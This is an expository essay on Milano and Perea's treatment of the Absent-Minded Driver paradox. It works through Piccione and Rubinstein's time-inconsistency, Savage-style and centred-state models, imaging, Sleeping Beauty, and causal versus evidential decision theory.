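# Milano and Perea on the Absent-Minded Driver: rational updating under imperfect recall

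## The driver's problem and Piccione and Rubinstein's inconsistency

In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) ask what a driver should believe and do at a highway exit when he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Silvia Milano is a philosopher at the University of Exeter. Andrés Perea, of Maastricht University, works mainly on epistemic game theory, the study of what players believe about one another's reasoning. The paper has two models, each with a single decision maker, and they give different answers. In the first, the driver is unsure at which exits his attention will lapse, and the plan he makes before the trip is still the best one when he sees an exit. In the second, he is unsure where he will end up and how far into the trip he is, and he should continue at an exit with probability about 0.53, whereas most earlier work gives 2/3.

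### The story and the best plan

The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the driver in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. He sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads into a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and must spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows all of this while planning, and he also knows that the exits look alike and that he will not remember the first if he reaches the second.

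An agent has imperfect recall if at some point he lacks information that he held earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein define it using information sets, which are groups of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent's experience at a point is the list of information sets he met on the way there and the actions he took at them. Recall is perfect if, within each information set, every point has the same experience, and imperfect otherwise. Absentmindedness is the form of imperfect recall in which two points on the same path belong to one information set. A card player who forgets what he saw in the first round has imperfect recall but may still know that he is in the second round, whereas the absent-minded driver cannot tell which intersection he has reached.

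Forgetfulness is only one way to read the model. Piccione and Rubinstein also imagine a driver who remembers every intersection perfectly but cannot work out that he is at the seventeenth. In a third reading, which they take from Isbell (1957), the "driver" is an organisation that must give the same simple instruction to agents who act at different times.

On any reading of the problem, the driver must plan the same action for every exit. Without randomising, he can plan either to leave or to continue. If he plans to leave, he turns off at the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he reaches the motel and gets 1. So he plans to continue, even though this means he won't get home.

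Then he comes to an exit. His plan is to pass both exits, so he assigns probability 1/2 to being at each, and leaving now appears to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Continuing is worth 1. He now wants to leave, although his preferences haven't changed since the bar and he knew there that he would see an exit. But a driver who reasons like this would have left at the first exit, so the exit in front of him must be the first, and he should continue.

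Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to a clash between two plausible principles. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not re-examine it unless his information or preferences change. The second is that he should maximise his expected payoff at every moment, given his beliefs. The principles are compatible while the driver is planning in the bar, but they conflict when he reaches the exit.

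Randomising improves the plan without removing the clash. Let π be the continuation probability, the chance with which the driver continues at each exit he reaches, with a fresh draw each time. He ends at the motel with probability π², at home with probability π(1 − π) and in the disastrous area with probability 1 − π. His expected payoff is

π² × 1 + π(1 − π) × 4 + (1 − π) × 0 = 4π − 3π².

The slope, 4 − 6π, is zero at π = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25. The driver has to randomise on the road, because a single toss in the bar between "always leave" and "always continue" never brings him home. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any single-agent problem without absentmindedness, some plan that does not randomise is at least as good as any that does.

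### Reviewing the plan at an exit

To review his plan on the highway, the driver needs a probability that he is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein's rule of consistent beliefs sets this to the first exit's long-run share of all the exits he would reach if he repeated the trip many times with the same plan. With π = 2/3, 900 trips bring him to the first exit 900 times and to the second about 600 times, so the probability that he is at the first is 900/1500, or 0.6. For any π, it is 1/(1 + π).

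Piccione and Rubinstein mention a second rule, Z-consistency, which counts trips instead of exits. It assigns each complete trip the probability it had in the bar and divides that probability equally among the exits along the trip. With π = 2/3, the first exit gets 1/3 from trips that end there plus half of the 2/3 from trips that continue, which makes 2/3. They call both rules reasonable and do not commit to either, though they work with the first. They note that beliefs formed by the second rule can lead an agent to accept unfavourable bets.

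Suppose now that the driver believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first exit, and considers a new continuation probability p, to use here and at any exit still to come. If this is the first exit, the change is worth 4p − 3p². If it is the second, he gets 1 with probability p and 4 otherwise, which is 4 − 3p. Weighing the two gives

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

| New continuation probability | Expected payoff, seen from an exit |
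|---|---|
| 0 (leave) | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 1.8 |
| 2/3 (keep the plan) | 1.6 |
| 1 (continue for certain) | 1.0 |

The best revision is p = 1/3, and the driver would switch to it. Milano and Perea instead say that he is tempted to leave with probability 1, because leaving is worth more than continuing. Leaving is worth more than continuing for certain, but no more than his existing plan, so he has reason only to continue less often. Their conclusion still holds, because 1/3 is better than his planned 2/3.

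The inconsistency does not depend on the figure 0.6. If α is the driver's belief that he is at the first exit, his best revised probability of continuing is (7α − 3)/(6α), or zero where that is negative. This equals the planned 2/3 only when α is 1. The driver therefore keeps to his plan only if he is sure that he has not yet passed an exit, a belief that Piccione and Rubinstein find unreasonable in someone who knows he is absentminded. Z-consistent beliefs do not remove the inconsistency either, since with α = 2/3 the driver would change his probability of continuing to 5/12.

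A strategy is time consistent, in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, if the driver finds no better one when he reviews it at an exit with beliefs consistent with it. Substituting α = 1/(1 + π) into the formula for the best revision gives (4 − 3π)/6. A driver who starts from 2/3 therefore moves to 1/3. If he adopts 1/3 as his plan, adjusts his beliefs to it and reviews again, he moves to 1/2, then to 5/12, and so on in shrinking steps around the one value that the formula leaves unchanged. That value solves π = (4 − 3π)/6, so π = 4/9 and the driver exits with probability 5/9.

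Evaluated from the bar, that strategy has an expected payoff of 32/27, about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan. The only time-consistent strategy therefore differs from the only optimal one. Piccione and Rubinstein call the time-consistency criterion very strong. It lets the driver at one exit decide what he will do at a later one, but a driver who knows that he may revise his plan again there would be naive to count on that.

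### Changing one choice at a time

They therefore try a weaker test, modified multiself consistency. The driver asks only whether he would gain by changing his choice at the present exit while his choice at the other exit stays as planned. He reasons as if a separate self stood at each exit and took the other's behaviour as given.

The plan to continue with probability 2/3 passes. Leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If this is the first exit and he continues, he will leave at the next one with probability 1/3 and get 4, or drive on with probability 2/3 and get 1, for an average of 2. If this is the second exit, continuing gets him 1. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, also 1.6. He is indifferent between the two, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

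This holds for other payoffs too. For any π, leaving now is worth 4π/(1 + π) and continuing now is worth (4 − 2π)/(1 + π). The difference is (4 − 6π)/(1 + π), and its numerator is the slope of the payoff that the driver maximised in the bar. The numerator has this form because a small rise in π changes his behaviour at the first exit, which he reaches for certain, and at the second, which he reaches with probability π, and consistent beliefs weight the two exits in the same proportion, 1 to π. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that every optimal strategy is modified multiself consistent. With Z-consistent beliefs, leaving at π = 2/3 would be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the driver would want to depart from his optimal strategy.

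Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, restate the result in philosophers' terms. They call the long-run-share rule generalised thirding. If the agent's beliefs follow this rule, the best plan is compatible with causal decision theory, which values a choice only by what it causes.

If the driver cannot randomise, no plan passes the test. A driver who plans to continue would gain by leaving now (an expected payoff of 2 rather than 1), and one who plans to leave would gain by continuing now (4 rather than 0). In other problems, a strategy can pass the test and still be worse than the best plan. Wei Dai listed these defects in the forum post *the absent minded driver* and asked why the driver needs a separate test on the road when he could work out the best plan again at each exit and carry it out.

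### Which test is the right one?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, hold that there is no paradox and that the weaker test, which they call action-optimality, is the only correct one. A driver at one exit can decide only what he does there. He knows the same reasoning will apply at the other exit, but because he is absentminded, he can coordinate the two choices only in the bar. Once he treats the other choice as given, what was best in the bar is also best at the exit. An early abstract by Aumann and colleagues called Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "unsound", which the revised abstract changed to "questionable".

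Economists have since built on this view. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2025) models a negotiator who cannot tell which round he is in. The negotiator has long-run-share beliefs and chooses his response to the present offer while taking his later responses as fixed. He can credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum because, for all he knows, more rounds will follow. Wittbrodt's illustrations include a committee whose mandate specifies which offers to accept regardless of how many rounds remain. Treating the decision-maker as separate selves seems natural enough for such a committee, but it is harder to accept for a single driver.

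Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that the paradox does not arise if the problem is properly formulated, with no information set containing two decision points on the same path. His version has two agents with identical payoffs. Chance determines which of them meets the first exit, and neither acts more than once. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each continues with probability 2/3.

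Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in the same journal issue. They pointed out that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. The agent who leaves is equally likely to come first, which gives a payoff of 0, or second, which gives 4. The average of 2 is more than the driver can get from any strategy in the original problem, so the two problems differ in substance.

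In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied that Aumann, Hart and Perry's assumptions were plausible but not compelling. They asked why a driver who changes his mind at one exit should not treat this as evidence about what he will do at the next, where he will face identical circumstances. As an illustration, they described a computer program that calculates the driver's strategy at each exit, which he then either confirms or replaces for good with a fixed continuation probability. If the program returns 2/3 and he has confirmed it at any earlier exit, then by the figures above he should now replace it with any fixed probability between 0 and 2/3. The only output he would never want to replace is to exit with probability 5/9 (the reply mistakenly prints "continue").

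Milano and Perea agree with this complaint. The two selves are stages of one person with the same reasoning ability, so if one chose differently, the other probably would too.

That leaves two assumptions about which choices a change of mind at an exit affects. If it affects only the present choice, 2/3 is stable, and if it affects every later choice as well, only 4/9 is. Piccione and Rubinstein found both assumptions somewhat appealing but thought "neither to be universally valid". They called commitment to the best plan the normative rule, but in their reply they said they were still confused about how to resolve the paradox. Their first paper also mentions a more radical solution, giving up maximising expected payoff in cases like this one. In Leonard Savage's classic theory of rational choice, the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. "I am at the second exit" does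 not meet this condition, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first.

### Does the driver learn anything?

Piccione and Rubinstein and their critics take for granted that a driver who sees an exit learns nothing relevant, since he knew he would see one. Milano and Perea call this the no-news assumption. It makes the driver's change of mind look irrational only when combined with the principle that beliefs should not change without news.

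Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, describe a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two identical exits, whatever its absentminded passenger wants. At the start, the passenger's probability that the car will pass both exits is 1/4. At an exit, it is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, because he may already be at the second. Suppose he is offered a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. He should refuse it at the start, where he would expect to lose $5, and accept it at an exit, where he would expect to gain $3.33. Yet he was certain at the start that he would reach an exit. Aumann and colleagues accept that he has received no new information, and conclude that under absentmindedness probabilities can change without any. The driver's valuation of his own plan also changes, from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 at an exit, before he has considered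 changing the plan.

Milano and Perea explain such shifts by denying the no-news assumption. They argue that a driver who sees an exit can rule out a possibility that was open to him before he set off, and that his beliefs change because he updates on that evidence in the ordinary way. Which possibility he rules out depends on how one describes his initial uncertainty, and their two models describe it differently.

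## The first model: a driver unsure which exits he will overlook

To update on what he sees, the driver needs a list of possibilities, some of which the evidence can rule out. Most writers on the problem use "I am at the first exit" and "I am at the second exit". Milano and Perea object that neither is a state in Savage's theory, and their first model replaces them with possibilities that are.

### Savage's two requirements

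Savage's theory treats a decision as a table. Each row is an act, each column is a state of the world, and each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. The agent gives every column a probability and values an act by averaging along its row. This works only if the states are mutually exclusive and their probabilities don't depend on which act the agent picks (act-state independence).

The two exits fail the first requirement because a trip that reaches the second exit has already reached the first. If the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, his chances of reaching the two exits add up to 5/3, and Piccione and Rubinstein's long-run-share rule divides by that total. They point out that this calculation resembles Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities on new evidence, only in notation, since the total can exceed 1. Milano and Perea think the overlap between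 the exits is also why Piccione and Rubinstein could not decide between the long-run-share rule and Z-consistency.

Act-state independence fails too. A driver who leaves at every exit is never at the second one, while a driver who always continues is there half the times he sees an exit, so the column "second exit" cannot have the same probability in both rows. Piccione and Rubinstein noted this dependence in their closing comments, and Milano and Perea find it in every later treatment they discuss except Gilboa's. Gilboa avoids it by splitting the driver into two agents who choose independently, but Milano and Perea want to avoid that split as well.

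### Four states and two acts

Before the trip, Milano and Perea's driver thinks he may be absentminded at neither exit, at the first only, at the second only, or at both. He knows that if he is absentminded at an exit, he will drive past it even if he planned to leave there, and will forget it for the rest of the journey. He chooses between two acts, continuing and leaving.

| | Absentminded at neither | At the first only | At the second only | At both |
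|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | motel (1) | motel (1) | motel (1) | motel (1) |
| Leave | disastrous area (0) | home (4) | disastrous area (0) | motel (1) |

If he chooses to continue, he ends up at the motel whether or not he notices the exits. If he chooses to leave, he gets home only if he overlooks the first exit and notices the second. If he notices the first, he turns off too early, and if he overlooks both, he drives on to the motel.

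These states are mutually exclusive, and the driver's plan does not affect where his attention lapses. The states do not specify where he is now or what he will do, and he remains a single person throughout.

Continuing is worth 1. Leaving is worth 4P(first only) + P(both), so he should plan to leave if

4P(first only) + P(both) ≥ 1,

and he is indifferent when the two sides are equal.

When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out being absentminded at both, because then he would never have noticed one. By Bayes' rule, he divides the probabilities of the other three states by 1 − P(both). Leaving is now worth 4P(first only)/(1 − P(both)), and continuing is still worth 1. Leaving is therefore at least as good if 4P(first only) ≥ 1 − P(both), which is the condition he used before the trip with one term moved to the other side. He has learned something, contrary to the no-news assumption, but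 it gives him no reason to change his plan.

### Why the news leaves the choice alone

Milano and Perea explain this with Savage's sure-thing principle. *The sure-thing principle* (Savage 2012), a chapter whose text dates from 1954, introduces the principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was. He should therefore buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

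Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage offered the principle only as an informal motivation for two of his formal axioms. One of these, separability, makes the choice between two acts depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. If the driver is absentminded at both exits, he reaches the motel whatever he chose, so he can ignore that column before the trip, and seeing an exit deletes only that column.

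Suppose his attention lapses at each exit with probability 1/2, independently. Each of the four states then has probability 1/4, and before the trip leaving is worth ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25. When he sees an exit, the three remaining states have probability 1/3 each, and leaving is worth 4/3. Continuing is worth 1 both times, so he plans to leave and does so. The advantage of leaving has grown from 1/4 to 1/3 because he has ruled out the state in which he overlooks both exits, where his choice makes no difference. In general, the advantage before the trip is the advantage at the exit multiplied by 1 − P(both), so the two advantages always have the same sign.

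If the driver lapses with probability a, the state "first only" has probability a(1 − a) and "both" has probability a². Leaving is then worth 4a(1 − a) + a² = 4a − 3a². This is the payoff formula from the original problem, except that lapses of attention replace deliberate randomising. The original driver could choose his continuation probability and would set it at 2/3, but Milano and Perea's driver cannot choose a and should leave if it is at least 1/3.

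When the driver first notices an exit, he believes with probability 1/(1 + a) that it is the first one on the highway, the same expression as in the long-run-share rule. With a = 2/3, this is 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, holding the same belief, wanted to continue less often than he had planned. The driver in this model already leaves at every exit he notices, so he cannot continue less often.

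### Does it solve the original problem?

Milano and Perea acknowledge that they have reformulated the problem, but they call the change minimal. In the original story, the driver is aware of each exit when he reaches it and forgets it afterwards. In their version, he may fail to notice an exit at all, in which case he drives past it without making a decision.

This seems more than a minimal change. The original driver is alert at every exit, so in the table he would give the state "neither" probability 1. Leaving would then be worth 0, and he would learn nothing from seeing an exit. Only a driver who might overlook both exits learns anything from noticing one. In the example above, the new driver has a 1/4 chance of never noticing an exit, whereas the original driver was certain in the bar that he would see one. The four-state model therefore gives no reason to reject the no-news assumption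 in the original problem. Milano and Perea need their second model for that, whose states include the driver's position in time.

One could reply that there is no special reason to treat the original formal model as the right one. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, distinguishes absentmindedness itself, as in the story of the driver, from formal models of it. The dissertation develops a general theory of decisions over time, called stochastic extensive forms. A single random draw at the start selects a decision tree, and the agents may learn more about the draw as they go along. No path in such a form can pass through the same information set twice, a condition Rapsch calls the Heraclitus property. This rules out Piccione and Rubinstein's model, because both exits lie on one path and belong to one information set.

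In an earlier paper, *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024), Rapsch proved that Gilboa's version of the problem can be written as a stochastic extensive form. The draw determines which of the two agents meets the first exit, and each agent can randomise using a private random signal. Both have perfect recall but don't know who comes first. Much of the paradox disappears under this description. Rapsch takes this as a sign that the paradox came from the formal model rather than from the phenomenon, and does not conclude that the story is incoherent.

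Milano and Perea could defend their four states in the same way, since a state of attention could serve as the random draw. But the defence works only if the new model still describes the same phenomenon. If Gilboa's agents both continue with probability π, they get the same payoff as the original driver does with that π. Milano and Perea's driver does not, since a plan to leave at every exit was worth 0 in the original story and is worth 1.25 in the example with even odds of a lapse.

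The older formal notion is still in use. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) defines absentmindedness much as Piccione and Rubinstein did. The paper also describes a close equivalence between choosing the best plan under imperfect recall and maximising a polynomial. The driver's 4π − 3π² is a small example, with a squared term because the same π applies at both exits. Planning under absentmindedness is therefore a well-defined mathematical problem, whatever one thinks about the driver's later change of mind.

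Piccione and Rubinstein expected that other kinds of forgetting would need new analytical frameworks. Their closing comments mention someone who would recognise the first intersection as the first but, on reaching the second, could not tell which of the two it was. Milano and Perea's driver is probably best seen as another case that needs its own model. Their model suits a driver who is liable to miss his turning, which was not the problem facing the man in the bar.

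### The act missing from the table

A second difficulty arises even if one accepts the new story. Milano and Perea do not discuss it, but it follows by calculation from their stated assumptions. Their driver forgets the exits at which he is absentminded, but they give no reason why he should forget an exit he notices. If he is absentminded at neither exit, he will remember the first when he reaches the second and know where he is.

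That makes a third act possible: continue at the first exit he notices and leave at the next. If he is absentminded at neither exit, this gets him home. In every other state he notices at most one exit, so he never leaves and ends up at the motel. The act is worth 1 + 3P(neither), which is at least as much as continuing throughout. In the example it is worth 1.75, compared with 1.25 for leaving at the first exit he notices.

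Adding this act does not bring back the conflict between plan and later choice. When he first notices an exit, the three remaining states are equally likely, and the new act is worth (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. Leaving at once is worth 4/3 and continuing throughout is worth 1, so he ranks the three acts as he did before the trip. If he then notices another exit, he knows it is the second and leaves, as he had planned. The sure-thing argument still applies, because all three acts lead to the motel if he overlooks both exits.

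The advice does change, however. With lapse probability a, the new act is worth 1 + 3(1 − a)².

| Lapse probability at each exit | Leave at the first exit noticed | Continue throughout | Continue at the first exit noticed, leave at the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.81 | 1 | 2.69 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 3/4 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.19 |

With only two acts, the driver should leave once the lapse probability reaches 1/3. With three acts, he should leave at the first exit he notices only if that probability is at least 2/3. Between those values, the driver in Milano and Perea's table turns off, but he would do better to drive on and watch for another exit.

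They could rule out the third act by stipulating that the driver also forgets the exits he notices. But then the original problem recurs in the state "neither", where he would again notice two exits he could not tell apart.

Without that stipulation, the driver has perfect recall in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, because he remembers the exits he noticed and never had any information about the ones he overlooked. They cite a well-known result that the optimal strategies of an agent with perfect recall are exactly his time-consistent ones. The driver's plan and later choice therefore agree in the four-state model, where he no longer forgets anything he once knew.

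## The second model: beliefs about destination and time

In their second model, Milano and Perea return to the original story, in which the driver doesn't overlook any exits. Each state specifies where his trip will end and how far along he is.

Philosophers call such states centred. In *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, Milano (2018) describes a centred world as a possible world paired with a centre, which picks out a time, place or person in that world. For example, a sailor with a detailed map of the region and a broken GPS knows what the region is like but not where he is in it. Similarly, the driver could know that his trip will end at the motel and still not know whether he has passed the first exit.

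### Six states and one piece of news

At time 1 the driver reaches the first exit. At time 2 he either reaches the second exit or, if he turned off at the first, is on his way into the disastrous area. Three destinations and two times give six centred states. Each destination keeps the probability it had in the bar, and Milano and Perea split that probability equally between the two times.

| Destination (payoff) | Time 1 | Time 2 |
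|---|---|---|
| Motel (1) | π²/2 | π²/2 |
| Home (4) | π(1 − π)/2 | π(1 − π)/2 |
| Disastrous area (0) | (1 − π)/2 | (1 − π)/2 |

When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out "disastrous area, time 2", because in that state he would have left the highway already. Its probability was (1 − π)/2, so the other five states have a total of (1 + π)/2. By Bayes' rule, he divides the probability of each by that total. Each motel state now has probability π²/(1 + π), each home state π(1 − π)/(1 + π), and "disastrous area, time 1" has (1 − π)/(1 + π). Adding the two times together for each destination, he values the trip at

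[2π² × 1 + 2π(1 − π) × 4]/(1 + π) = (8π − 6π²)/(1 + π).

The slope has the same sign as 8 − 12π − 6π², which is zero when 3π² + 6π − 4 = 0. The positive solution is π = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. For a driver at an exit, the expected payoff is about 1.67 with this probability of continuing and 1.6 with the planned 2/3.

Counting trips helps to explain why the answer is lower than 2/3. Out of 900 trips with π = 2/3, 400 end at the motel, 200 at home and 300 in the disastrous area. The driver sees two exits on each motel or home trip but only one on each trip to the disastrous area, so 300 of the 1,500 exits he sees are on trips that end there. His chance of ending up in the disastrous area is therefore 1/5 when he is at an exit, compared with 1/3 when he was in the bar, so he is more willing to risk turning off.

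### How this differs from Piccione and Rubinstein

The probabilities of the three time-1 states add up to 1/(1 + π), which is the belief about location that Piccione and Rubinstein called consistent. They had suggested a similar foundation for it in their Example 5, where chance picks left or right with equal probability. There is one decision point on the left and two on the right, and the agent reaches the second one on the right only if he continues at the first. He can't tell any of the three apart. Piccione and Rubinstein pair each direction with each of two times and give each of the four combinations probability 1/4. The agent then updates by Bayes' rule when he learns that he is at a decision point. If he always continues, he assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three points.

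Milano and Perea apply the same construction to the driver, but they let his belief change with the plan he is evaluating. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver values a new continuation probability p at α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p), where α is his belief that this is the first exit. He keeps the α that fits his old plan while he varies p, which leads to a continuation probability of 4/9. Setting α to 1/(1 + p) instead turns this formula into Milano and Perea's, (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

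The earlier answers of 2/3 and 4/9 came from different assumptions about where a new continuation probability would apply, and 0.53 comes from a third assumption.

| Where the new probability would apply | Stable or best value |
|---|---|
| At the present exit only | 2/3 |
| Here and at any later exit | 4/9 |
| At every exit, including one he may have passed already | 0.53 |

In the last row, the driver's belief about his location must change with his choice, because he is less likely to have reached the second exit if he continues less often at the first.

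The figure of 0.53 predates Milano and Perea's paper. Schwarz derived the same formula and the same maximum in a 2008 draft, *The Absentminded Driver*, and credited the formula to the appendix of Rabinowicz's *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003). Schwarz accepted the no-news assumption and so took the result as a sign that something had gone wrong. Milano and Perea hold that the driver does get news, because he learns that he is not in the sixth state. How much this news matters depends on how probable that state was beforehand.

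### Why half?

Milano and Perea imagine that nature picks one of the two times at random within each history, with equal chances by symmetry. For the motel and home trips, the split makes no difference to the best π, because the driver is at an exit at both times and so seeing an exit rules out neither time.

It does matter for trips to the disastrous area. Let γ be the weight on time 1 in such a trip. Seeing an exit then removes a probability of (1 − γ)(1 − π), and the driver values the trip at (4π − 3π²)/(γ + (1 − γ)π). The best π solves

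4γ − 6γπ − 3(1 − γ)π² = 0.

| Weight γ on time 1 | Best continuation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3/4 | 0.61 |
| 1/2 | 0.53 |
| 1/4 | 0.41 |

The best π approaches 0 as γ approaches 0. The value 0.53 therefore depends on the driver starting with γ = 1/2 as well as on Bayesian updating.

The model divides each trip into two periods, but adding more periods without exits makes no difference, provided that every trip has the same number of periods and all periods within a trip have equal weight. When the driver sees an exit, he rules out the added periods. That still leaves two periods for each trip to the motel or home and one for each trip to the disastrous area.

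However, the model requires the trips to be equally long. If a trip ended as soon as the driver turned off at the first exit, it would have only one period, γ would be 1, and the best π would be 2/3. It seems odd that his choice at an exit should depend on how long he would then spend in the disastrous area. He could avoid this dependence by giving equal weight to every exit he would reach over many trips, regardless of how long he spends elsewhere. But that is Piccione and Rubinstein's long-run-share rule, and a driver who starts from it doesn't need to include a sixth state and then rule it out.

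### Imaging and the return of 2/3

Milano and Perea recover 2/3 within their model either by setting γ to 1 or by replacing Bayes' rule with imaging, a method of updating that David Lewis discussed in 1976. Bayes' rule divides the probability of an excluded state among all the remaining states in proportion to their existing probabilities, whereas imaging moves all of it to the most similar remaining state. Under imaging, the probability of "disastrous area, time 2" therefore moves to "disastrous area, time 1", and each destination returns to the probability it had in the bar. The driver again values the trip at 4π − 3π², so 2/3 is best whatever the time weights are.

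With equal time weights, an imaging driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 also believes with probability 2/3 that he is at the first exit. Z-consistency gave the same belief, under a rule that *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls generalized double halving. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver was not content with his plan when he held that belief, because he still expected to leave with probability 1/3 if this was the first exit. The imaging driver assigns probability 1/3 to "disastrous area, time 1", which is half of the 2/3 he assigns to time 1. Supposing this is the first exit, he therefore gives himself a 1/2 chance of leaving, although he randomises so as to leave with probability only 1/3. Schwarz's 2008 draft gets back to 2/3 by including this shift from 1/3 to 1/2 in the calculation.

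Milano and Perea reject both ways of recovering 2/3 because they think each exposes the driver to sure-loss bets. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) objects more directly to moving all the excluded probability to one state. In the example, you don't know which day of June it is. Someone tosses a fair coin, and if it lands heads on any day but 1 June, you will die within five seconds. You survive, so heads is possible only if today is 1 June, and by Bayes' rule your belief in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/31. If you instead move all the excluded probability to "heads and 1 June", your belief in heads stays at 1/2, which Ackermans calls absurd.

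### Sleeping Beauty

Ackermans's example is about the Sleeping Beauty problem, which has the same structure as Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 5. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, making her forget the first waking before the second. Thirders say that when she wakes, she should assign probability 1/3 to heads, and halfers say 1/2.

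Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* treats the Sleeping Beauty problem in the same way as the driver's. There are four centred states, one for each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday, and on waking Beauty rules out "heads, Tuesday". If γ is the weight she initially puts on Monday given heads, her belief in heads becomes γ/(1 + γ). This is 1/3 for γ = 1/2 and 1/2 for γ = 1, so the two camps can agree on how Beauty should update while disagreeing about what she should believe beforehand. The driver's belief that he will end up in the disastrous area follows the same formula if he tosses a fair coin at each exit.

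One objection is that Beauty could never find herself in the state she rules out, since she would be asleep. Milano replies that people assign probabilities to things they could never learn. For example, a traveller buying insurance may consider the chance of dying in a plane crash. The objection is weaker in the driver's case, because he would be awake in the disastrous area and would presumably notice that he had left the highway.

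Another objection is that on Sunday Beauty knows that it is neither Monday nor Tuesday, and in the bar the driver knows that the trip has not begun, so it is unclear when all the centred states are open possibilities. Milano answers that beliefs held in advance can be conditional. Someone packing for Vienna can consider how likely it is to be cold there on the day of the visit, though that day has not come. On this account, the driver's six probabilities are what he would believe on the supposition that the time is 1 or 2 and he can't tell which. He can then rule out some of the possibilities when he sees an exit. But in the bar he was already certain that he would see an exit at time 1, so seeing one is new information only relative to that supposition, and nothing in the story puts him in the position it describes.

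Ackermans gives Beauty such a position by having her dream lucidly on both mornings, whichever way the coin lands. While dreaming, she believes in heads to degree 1/2 and does not know which day it is. When the researchers wake her, she rules out "heads, Tuesday", so her belief in heads must fall below 1/2. If she treats the day and the coin as independent while dreaming, and the two days as equally likely, it falls to exactly 1/3. The equivalent for the driver would be to doze off on the road and, before looking out of the window, wonder how far he had got.

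The dispute over Sleeping Beauty is still open, though Ackermans reports that most published positions are thirder. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends halfing while granting that Beauty's evidence on waking supports 1/3. Schwarz argues that an agent who is bound to lose information should update in whatever way maximizes the expected accuracy of her later beliefs, and that for Beauty this means staying at 1/2. In the blog post *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz says that the answer depends on whether there are norms for how beliefs should change over time as well as for beliefs at a single moment. Ackermans objects that Schwarz's updating principle has highly counterintuitive consequences.

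Resolving that dispute would not determine what the driver should do. Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes, so γ alone determines her belief in heads, but the driver's choices affect how many exits he sees. Milano and Perea accept that act-state independence still fails in this model, because π appears in the probability of every state. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver chooses 4/9 and Aumann and colleagues' driver chooses 2/3, though both have thirder beliefs. Getting 0.53 also requires specifying how the driver should evaluate a choice that is correlated with where he is.

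### Causal and evidential evaluation

In causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, whereas in evidential decision theory, what the choice indicates also matters. If the driver decides to continue less often, this indicates that he does the same at the other exit, since he reasons the same way there. But if he has already passed that exit, his decision now does not affect what he did there.

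Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, combines evidential and causal theory with both halfing and thirding, and finds that all four combinations lead to different solutions. According to Milano and Perea, the states in Schwarz's analysis specify which exit the driver is at and, if it is the first, what he would do at the second. If he can't randomise, then under evidential theory he should continue, as he planned in the bar. Causal theory gives no stable answer, because the more confident he is that he continues, the more attractive leaving becomes. He may end up undecided, with the two options looking equally good. If he can randomise, the causal analysis leads to 2/3, and evidential theory with thirder beliefs leads to 0.53.

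The evidential thirder departs from the plan he made in the bar. One explanation is that he counts trips that reach both exits twice and then credits each choice with the payoff of the whole trip. A causal thirder also counts those trips twice, but credits each choice only with its own effect. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that the causal thirder always maximises the expected payout in additive problems, where payoffs from separate choices add up, and that a halfer sometimes does not. The driver's problem isn't additive, because what he gains by leaving at the second exit depends on his having continued at the first. Even so, the best plan passes the causal thirder's test, as Piccione and Rubinstein proved, but fails the evidential thirder's.

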